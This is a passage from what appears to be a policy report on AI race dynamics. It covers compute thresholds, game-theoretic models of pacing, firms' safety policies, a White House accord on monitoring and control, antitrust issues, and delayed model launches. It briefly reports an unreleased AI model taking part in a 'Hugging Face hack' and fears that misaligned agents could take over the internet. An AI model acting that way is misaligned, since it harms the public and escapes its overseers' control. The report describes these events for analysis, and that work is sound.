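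A fixed threshold becomes less useful as methods improve. Epoch AI describes how better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Suppose a model takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train today and each round of improvements cuts the requirement to a third. After one round, an equally capable model needs 10^26 operations, which no longer exceeds California's threshold. After three more rounds, it needs less than 4 × 10^24, which is also below Europe's.

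A firm that wanted to stay under a threshold could train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, or have the model use more computing power on each answer, which doesn't count as training. The EU has partly blocked the first method, because the AI Act's explanatory text counts computing power used to generate artificial training data towards the total. California's definition doesn't mention this use of computing power.

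Redesigning a model to avoid required tests can speed up or slow down its launch. If the tests take three months and the redesign takes one, the firm saves two months. If the redesign takes five months, complying is faster, though a firm that expected to use the new design for several models might still choose to redesign.

California's law currently gives firms little reason to redesign a model to avoid it, since publishing a report costs far less. They would have more reason if the state required independent testing but kept the same threshold. A measure that works tolerably well for deciding who must publish a report could then fail when the state uses it to decide whose launch it can stop.

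The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value depends on keeping them up to date. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists what the department must consider, including whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check. Developers can tell in advance if the definition is based on computing power, because they plan how much to use. Testing for dangerous abilities would measure the danger more directly, but nobody knows the result until the model exists.

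A limit could also be based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But Kaplan points out that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. A firm could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable by putting more effort into reinforcement learning.

### Why a leading firm may welcome rules

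A leading firm may support a rule because the rule also binds its rivals. In the earlier example of two identical firms, a compulsory one-year delay raised each firm's expected profit from 10 to 30.9. A firm may also favour a rule it already follows. Anthropic was already publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks when it endorsed California's law in September 2025. The law cost it little extra and prevented competitors from saving money by having no plan.

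Established firms may also support regulation to keep new firms out. Suppose two established firms would earn 40 each without a third competitor, or 28 each if a third firm entered the market and earned 8. A rule that costs every firm 10 would make entry unprofitable and leave the established firms with 30 each. They would gain 2 each even if the rule did nothing for safety. If the rule exempted the newcomer, they would earn only 18 each and would probably oppose it.

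California's $500 million revenue threshold weakens the motive to avoid regulation by exempting small developers from the heaviest duties. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the law's effects for years.

Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^25 operations and drew criticism from opposite sides. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

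Safety advocates thought the bill too weak. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Critics said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

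Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's existing proposals as a bill, and that the draft left out some measures the company would like to become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this defence and rejects it, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is understood to be asking for what the bill contains.

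The draft's threshold is consistent with more than one motive. It could help Anthropic by burdening start-ups as their models grew. But Kaplan's figures imply that a limit of 10^26 would exempt most of Anthropic's own 2026 models, so the draft's lower limit would probably cover more of those too. The high bar for blocking a model would protect every developer that was ready to launch, though it would help a company with a frontier model more than a start-up without one.

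A rule that keeps competitors out could still make the race safer. Wioletta Dziuda's model with Bueno de Mesquita and Polborn predicts more danger as the number of firms grows. She told UChicago Harris (2026) that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have room to work on both safety and capability. The established firms would profit from this policy whether or not they spent the support on safety, so the government would need to check how they used the money.

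## Whether rivals can slow down together

Some AI executives say they would slow down if their competitors did too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every other developer joined, and he said "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh wrote two months before *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, begins with this exchange and examines when two profit-seeking firms would stop without an agreement.

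### Where two racing firms would stop

In the model, two firms advance at the same speed, and each can stop for good at any time. As in the later paper, each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and a disaster would end both firms' income. The risk of disaster depends only on the leading firm's technology level. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

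A firm keeps advancing as long as its proportional gain from doing so exceeds the risk of losing everything. For example, a step that raises all future profit by 10% is worth taking at a 6% risk, but not at a 12% risk.

In an invented example, the gain is 0.24 − 0.02 × the firm's own technology level + 0.006 × its rival's level, and the hazard is 0.01 × the leader's level. The gain shrinks as the firm's technology matures and is larger when the rival is stronger.

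| Firm's level | Gain if the rival is at 0 | Gain if the rival is at the same level | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.120 | 0.156 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.020 | 0.086 | 0.11 |

A firm whose rival had never started would stop at 8, and two evenly matched firms would stop by 10. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the leader always stops between these two points if each firm sees immediately when the other stops and knows that the other is rational.

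A firm that reached 10 and saw its rival stop would stop too. Each firm can therefore stop at 10, confident that the other will follow, so neither goes further. In Tan's model, shared harm cancelled out because one player was about to launch whatever the other did. Here, shared harm gives both firms a reason to stop, because each can respond when the other stops.

The firms would still earn more if both stopped earlier, because each ignores the profit that its own progress takes from the other. If a step by one firm at level 10 reduces the other's profit by 4%, a step by both raises each firm's profit by only 6%, while the hazard is 10%.

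The result changes if the technology stays dangerous after development stops. A firm then bears the existing hazard whether or not it continues, so it compares its gain with the increase in the hazard. At a discount rate of 10%, the two firms in the example would stop at a level of about 14 instead of 10. A more dangerous technology could prolong the race. Adding 0.1 to the hazard at every level would lower the original stopping point from 10 to about 6 but raise the new one from 14 to 15, because firms that already face a high risk have less future profit to protect. The version with lasting danger seems closer to a world in which firms keep using the systems they have built.

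### When a firm cannot see its rival stop

If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop loses ground while the other keeps racing and the danger continues. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 25%, and the discount rate is 10%. Suppose also that the hazard is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. Under the formulas in *Racing to Ruin*, both firms may rationally race until disaster occurs if each would take more than 15 years, on average, to find out that the other had stopped. With a hazard of 0.55 a year, the threshold is six years.

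When detection is fast enough, the firms always stop eventually. But each would prefer to stop second, so they may continue past the point where they would have stopped with perfect information. The expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as detection gets faster.

Distrust does more damage. A firm may fear that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. With a hazard of 1 and an average detection time of two years, both firms race until disaster if each thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that the other is willing to stop. Between 9% and 17%, they may stop together or race endlessly. Above 17%, two firms that are both willing to stop become less likely to race endlessly as trust grows. These thresholds are low because the danger is so extreme. At a hazard of 0.55, the firms need at least 44% trust to avoid an endless race.

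Faster detection can undermine an agreement to stop, unless it is fast enough that one firm will stop first. Two firms that have agreed to stop on a certain date may each be tempted to continue until they confirm that the other has stopped, and the sooner they can confirm it, the less they lose by waiting. At a trust level of about 8% and a hazard of 1, an agreed date can work if detection takes more than about 2.3 years. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, both firms race. If it takes less than seven months, a firm is willing to stop first, because a rival that is also willing to stop would soon follow.

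### Keeping pace with safety research

In the September paper, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can slow down, pause and restart. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate as alignment research advances and institutions prepare. There is no danger until the leading firm's capability passes the threshold. Pacing means advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

Suppose that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 40% and lowers its rival's by 20%. The threshold rises at half of full speed, and the hazard is the same however far the leader is above it. The outcome depends on the hazard:

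| Hazard above the threshold | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | They race, and permanent pacing is impossible |
| 10% to 20% | They may both race or both pace |
| Above 20% | Pacing is stable, but a race in which both always go at full speed is not |

When both firms race, their profits grow by 20% a year, the difference between 40% and 20%. When both pace, profits grow by 10% a year. Racing therefore adds ten percentage points of growth, so if the hazard is below 10%, both firms would rather race together than pace together. In that case, an agreement to pace wouldn't help them, although the public might still want one.

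If only growth above 20% is dangerous, even a rival that never slows down doesn't justify racing all the time. A leader that slows from 40% growth to 20% avoids all the danger until its rival catches up.

Each firm's expectations about the other matter most in the middle range, where both would be better off slowing down together but one that slows down alone may lose its lead and gain nothing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader earns 0.345 for each unit of its initial profit if it races from the start, and 0.340 if it lets a rival that never slows down catch up. Letting the rival catch up is the better choice if the rival would then slow down too. The firms can hold each other to the slower pace by threatening to race for ever if either speeds up.

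Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If the threshold rose at three quarters of full speed, one limit would fall from 10% to 5% and the other from 20% to 10%.

Restraint also has to start early. With a hazard of 15% in the example, two evenly matched firms that had passed the threshold would pause for up to 15 months to let safety catch up. That is long enough if they are no more than about eight months of full-speed development ahead of safety. If they were further ahead, both would race on, because waiting would make them give up too much growth and expose them to danger for too long.

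### Progress that rivals cannot see

A firm that promises to pace itself could secretly race inside its laboratory. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming rivals see a system only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. If the lag is a year and safety advances at half speed, a firm that cheats can build a six-month lead before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it cannot close the gap.

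With the numbers from the last example and a discount rate of 25%, their formulas give the longest lag at which pacing can last:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag between building and deploying a system |
|---|---|
| 11% | 8 months |
| 12% | 17 months |
| 15% | 4 years |
| 20% or more | Any length |

Some of these limits are long compared with the time AI companies usually take to release an AI model. But a few months of secrecy can end pacing if it is only slightly more profitable than racing. The model also assumes that a system poses no danger until it is deployed, whereas an unreleased AI model took part in the Hugging Face hack.

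Fudenberg and Koh conclude that a firm can benefit from revealing its internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. The evaluator would reassure rivals that the firm was not racing, so they would have less reason to race.

### One firm slowing down, or all of them

In Gan's scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to complete the transition to an AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their combined payoff would lengthen the transition to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe to about 6%.

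The rule is close to a ban on capability research, which would get only 0.06% of each laboratory's computing power. If the rule could delay AGI's arrival by no more than 12 months, it could reduce the probability of catastrophe to 47% at best.

The next table shows what happens if only one laboratory limits its research and the other two choose their own speed.

| Computing power the restrained laboratory spends on capability research | What its rivals choose | Catastrophe if only one is restrained | Catastrophe if all follow the same limit |
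|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Gan stresses that one laboratory's restraint achieves only 27% to 30% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to every laboratory. Even so, it would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, a very large benefit to the public. But Gan's formulas imply that the laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize would fall from one in three to about one in a hundred.

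These results depend on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose most of the other inputs, including the value of the prize and the speed at which research becomes more productive. If the race carried a 25% probability of catastrophe instead, the common rule would reduce it to about 4%. The rule would still help, but how much depends heavily on how dangerous the race is.

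Gan also finds that laboratories would voluntarily slow to the common rule's pace if each published every capability discovery immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each would bear the full risk that its research created. In practice, firms publish late and keep some work private, and foreign competitors can read what they publish.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic once promised to slow down regardless of what its rivals did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, required it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause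 training of more powerful models".

The company replaced that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

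The old promise was less firm than it sounded. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy already allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone involved in the policy.

The company did not abandon delay altogether. Its new policy has an appendix on competitors, which applies mainly to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

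| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety case | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
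| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table includes no promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind. In late 2026 the leading American companies are only a few months apart, so Anthropic would rarely have the lead that the first promise requires. The second promise requires evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single secretive one could keep it from taking effect. If every firm adopted only that promise, each could wait for the others to prove themselves first. Anthropic's July 2026 version still had an appendix on competitors.

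The argument for the revision depends partly on Anthropic being safer than its rivals. Gan assumes that all the laboratories are equally dangerous, so a pause by any of them helps. A pause by an unusually careful laboratory would remove less danger and might leave it with less influence over the others. Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic is safer, just as they can't easily check the claim that a firm must lead because others are less careful.

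OpenAI's policy also depends on what rivals do. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

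That last condition concerns relative safety. If a rival's system had a 20% chance of causing a disaster and OpenAI's had a 5% chance, OpenAI could let its own risk rise to 19% and still have the safer system. Only its judgment about the overall risk would stop it from doing so.

### Amodei's call for pacing

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement urging the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI down. Amodei adopted its title for his essay that September. He had become convinced that AI's ability to build its successors could grow faster than people's ability to control it. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face hack might be able to take over the entire internet.

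Amodei proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

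Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of openness makes pacing easier to sustain, but only if rivals learn how fast a company is moving. An evaluator who reported only on safety practices could miss a company secretly speeding up. The promise also leaves each company free to choose its own speed until the second step.

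### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor to assess the controls, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

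The agreement creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks was more satisfied and said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed. In Gan's scenario, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of every laboratory's computing power would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The laboratories would offset part of the benefit by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The same increase in safety research, combined with a common rule on speed, would cut the probability to 4.1%.

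The accord's auditors could in principle make a slowdown easier to verify. But they report to the board of the company they audit, and the company doesn't have to publish their findings. A competitor would therefore learn little that would help it decide whether to slow down in return.

### When competition law forbids a slowdown

Competition law normally protects customers from firms that agree to hold back better products. If three drug companies agreed to delay their new medicines by a year, a court would probably treat them as a cartel. It could treat AI companies that agreed to train their next models more slowly in much the same way, even if their purpose was to prevent a disaster. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

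Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI down in breach of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. They base the complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

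American law allows rivals to make similar decisions independently, so public support for slowing down does not by itself prove an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can restrain themselves just by watching and responding to each other. But this works only if each firm makes its intentions visible, and the lawsuit shows how plaintiffs can use such signals as evidence of an agreement. Fear of being sued could make firms less open about their plans.

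The form of an agreement also affects its legal risk. Gan notes that, according to Department of Justice guidance, authorities weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting instead of condemning them outright. Gan's analysis supports treating safety standards and limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but it doesn't show that an exemption would be harmless. An American waiver also might not be enough for companies that sell worldwide, because, as Constantin observes, they have nobody to ask for one in Europe.

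In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until political leaders take charge. A narrower arrangement might let companies share warnings about dangerous behaviour through an independent body without discussing launch dates. That would carry less risk of a cartel but would not assure a firm that its rivals were slowing down.

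### Whether pacing protects the leaders

A slowdown could also preserve the leaders' position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to go public. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, whose firm backs AI start-ups.

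Slowing every firm equally favours whoever is ahead. If a challenger is six months behind and every firm halves its speed, the challenger needs a year to reach the leader's present level. During that year, the leader can keep selling the best product and faces less pressure to spend money on the next one.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader slows down while the follower races to catch up, and they pace together only once they are level. A leader that accepted those terms would give up its advantage, so critics could hardly accuse it of protecting itself. Amodei, by contrast, says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Leading companies may accept his plan more readily, but it is easier to mistake for protectionism.

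The leading firms' interest in a slowdown doesn't make it harmful, but there is a stronger objection to letting them choose the limit. They could set it to maximise their combined profit, as Gan's common rule does. That rule requires a drastic slowdown because a catastrophe would destroy the profits too. In a less dangerous race, the firms might agree on a limit that was too lax for the public, or one that mainly kept out competitors.

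### Developers in other countries

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, says it is rare for the major laboratories to agree on something so critical, but that other forces are still pushing for faster development.

American firms can slow down by themselves only as far as their lead over Chinese developers allows, and Epoch AI puts that lead at seven months on average. If American firms halved their speed while Chinese developers kept theirs, the lead would last 14 months and give the American firms seven extra months for safety work. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and Gan's common rule would take more than four years longer than the race. Either delay would use up the present lead unless Chinese developers also slowed down.

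Rivals might slow down somewhat even without an agreement. A company that is catching up can learn from the leader's published research and products, and a slower leader gives it less to learn from. If followers depend heavily on copying, the American lead would shrink less than the calculation suggests. But they could also move ahead by themselves once they had caught up.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China. If both governments believed the danger was great enough, each could gain by pacing as long as the other did. But each would need to see inside the other's laboratories and trust that no secret project existed elsewhere. A company can invite METR into its offices much more easily than China can admit American inspectors to its data centres. Amodei puts global coordination last among his steps and accepts that compliance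 would be hard to verify.

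## How people, AI models and companies have behaved

The models in this report assume that players work out which choice benefits them most. Evidence on how real players behave comes from laboratory games, sales data and a few launches that companies delayed or rushed.

### People in a two-player race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later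 round, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time under the 60% maximum had a 30% chance of losing everything.

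Even with the 90% maximum, players still have a strong incentive to choose Unsafe once. Two players who choose Safe in all nine rounds tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright with 110.4 points but has a 10% chance of losing them, so the expected score is 99.4. The other player ends up with 8.6.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Their two main preregistered predictions were that people would play more safely under the 90% maximum than under the 60% maximum, and that people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither, and the rates of Unsafe play at 60% and 90% were almost identical. People chose Unsafe more often under the 10% maximum, which the researchers added later.

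The strongest of the other patterns they found was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In one of their analyses, the odds were 2.4 times as high. Part of this may reflect differences between pairs, since some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. When they gave each pair its own baseline, the estimated effect fell by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance.

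The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices. After rounds in which both players chose Safe, players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect of being ahead was the opposite. The experiment only modestly supports the prediction, from Armstrong and colleagues' model, that a team will gamble if it knows it is behind.

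If people do copy their opponents, the opening moves matter, because two players who both start with Safe will stay safe and two who both start with Unsafe will never return to Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. Under the 10% maximum, the most common strategy was to choose Unsafe every time. Under the 60% maximum, it was to open with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and under the 90% maximum, it was to open with Safe and then copy. Copying also resembles the threats that hold Fudenberg and Koh's firms to a slower pace.

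### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven language models into the same two-player game and compared them with the human players. People chose Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds. The models ranged from 17% to 83%:

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
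| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The models responded to risk differently, which the averages do not show. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time when the maximum risk was 10% and 54% of the time when it was 90%. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5-nano rarely chose Unsafe at any level. People's choices varied much more from person to person than any single model's did from race to race.

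Instructions had a much larger effect on the models than attitudes to risk had on people. When Pham and colleagues told a model that its company's executive was highly risk-seeking instead of highly cautious, Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played.

Pham and colleagues found no steady increase in unsafe choices when they added players to the game, although the theory in earlier sections mostly predicts that more rivals mean less safety. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. But the payoffs changed along with the number of players, so these results don't isolate the effect of adding rivals.

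The models may also have understood the game poorly. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven in the table. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17%.

Neither study can show how a company would behave. Players in these games answer to no board, investors or regulator, and they can't negotiate with their opponent. They also see every move the opponent makes, whereas a real developer may not learn for months that a rival has cut its testing. A setback hurts only the player who suffers it, so the games leave out shared harm, which the results of Tan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues depend on. And because every player had a rival, the experiments can't show that competition made anyone less careful than they would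 have been alone.

### What release dates reveal

Sales records come closer to real decisions. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) reconstructed weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, the marketplace that Fradkin studied. They call a model version "frontier" if it is in the most capable tenth of those available at its release.

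A typical frontier version loses half its share of the marketplace's revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and has about 4% of its initial share left after a year. Newer versions from rivals take about four fifths of what it loses. A version's share halves in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but doesn't fall in translation during the first year.

These figures make delay look more expensive than it did in the running example, where waiting cost the firm only 10% a year in interest. Suppose a finished model's share halves every 12 weeks because rivals keep improving, whether or not the model is on sale. If the market doesn't grow, the model would earn about 41% of its lifetime revenue in the first nine weeks, and launching nine weeks late would lose that money for good. If the market triples each year, the loss is about 28%, compared with less than 2% from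 interest alone.

But OpenRouter's customers switch unusually easily, and a firm can use the delay to improve its model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead in capability shrinks by about 40% to 50% a year, far more slowly than sales of any one version fall. A firm therefore loses much less from a delay if it continues its research than if it holds back a finished product unchanged.

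Zhang and colleagues also looked at when the market leader launched. Anthropic had the largest revenue on the marketplace in 106 of 116 weeks, and it released 8 of the 30 frontier versions in that part of the data. The median Anthropic release among those 8 came a week after a rival's frontier release.

The other 22 frontier versions came out about five weeks apart on average. If Anthropic's release dates had been unrelated to them, its typical release would have come three to four weeks after the latest rival version. The actual gap of one week is noticeably shorter, but with only eight releases, this could be a coincidence.

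Training a frontier model takes more than a week, so Anthropic cannot have developed these versions in response to the releases they followed. It may have already finished the models and chosen when to release them, or it may have hurried the last stage of preparation. Several companies may also have become ready at about the same time, for instance because new chips reached them together. The dates alone don't show which of these happened or how thoroughly anyone tested.

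### A model in which firms release too seldom

Zhang and colleagues also built a model of release timing. In it, the research frontier advances at a steady rate for two equal developers. Each month, each developer either pays a fixed cost to release a version at the frontier or keeps its current version. Customers divide their spending according to how good the versions are. The next table shows how many releases each developer makes a year if the two compete, if they form a cartel to maximise their combined profit, and if a social planner decides for them.

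| Cost of a release, as a share of the market's annual revenue | Cartel | Competing firms | Social planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.8% | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 6% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4 |

(At costs between 1% and 3%, the competing firms never settle into a stable pattern.)

Competition could lead firms to release new versions too often, because a firm profits from taking its rival's sales even though that shift in sales doesn't benefit society. It could also lead them to release too rarely, because customers benefit from a better version by more than the firm can charge them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the first effect is about three quarters as strong as the second, so competing firms release less often than would be best for society.

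The planner counts profits and customers' benefits but not the risk of catastrophe. If one more release a year would add 2 to the planner's total but carry a 0.5% chance of a disaster causing 1,000 in harm, the expected harm would be 5, more than the gain, and the planner should forgo the release. If the risk is large enough, even the cartel's pace may be too fast.

The model also leaves out this report's main reason to delay, because waiting never makes a version safer in it. Releases don't speed up research either, since the frontier advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. OpenAI defends frequent releases, which it calls "iterative deployment", as a way for people to learn from small steps, but this is little help if a single step can be disastrous. The model is therefore useful for judging how often to update a chatbot, but much less useful for deciding when to launch an AGI.

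### Early launches that companies held back

OpenAI set the precedent for holding back a language model in February 2019. It announced GPT-2, a program that wrote passable English, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. In the meantime, OpenAI worked on detecting machine-written text, and outside researchers studied possible misuse. By August, two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing power. OpenAI later reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics called the episode a publicity stunt. The delay did OpenAI little harm, because it had no commercial product at the time.

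GPT-4 had far more commercial value. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and launched it in March 2023. The company said it had spent six months improving the model's alignment, and more than 50 outside experts helped look for dangers. Any developer needs some months to turn a trained model into a product, so not all of the time before launch counts as a delay for safety. OpenAI also asked forecasters how the launch might affect the race between developers. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the pressure on others to speed up, but OpenAI did not wait.

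The race had already begun during those months. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, using a weaker model than GPT-4. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, and in the same week Microsoft began offering a search chatbot that ran on an early version of GPT-4. Some members of the public were therefore using GPT-4 about five weeks before its official launch.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not launch it until March 2023, when public models had nearly caught up. It later said it had used the model for safety research instead of releasing it because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic was also a young company without an established product or sales team, which may also have made an early launch less attractive.

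Anthropic delayed launching Claude to avoid starting a race, which could work only as long as nobody else started one. OpenAI did so within months by releasing ChatGPT. Three years later, ChatGPT still had a far larger audience than Claude. An earlier launch might or might not have changed that.

OpenAI delayed its 2025 open-weight model twice and gave a different explanation each time. In June Altman postponed it to later in the summer, saying the research team had done something unexpected that would be worth the wait. On 11 July, days before the new launch date, he postponed it again for more safety tests, pointing out that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. The company released the model on 5 August, about three weeks late.

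Before the release, OpenAI trained versions of the model to be as useful as possible for biological and cyber attacks, to see what a criminal could achieve. It concluded that even these versions stayed below the level its safety policy classed as "High". This work fits well with OpenAI's stated reason for the delay. But on the day of the second postponement, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, and other Chinese developers followed within weeks. OpenAI may have wanted time to make its own model compare better, or to fit the release around GPT-5, which it launched two days after this model. No public evidence shows that either consideration caused the delay.

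### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In the best-documented case, Anthropic staff started using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. On 7 April the company announced the model and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that this was because AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

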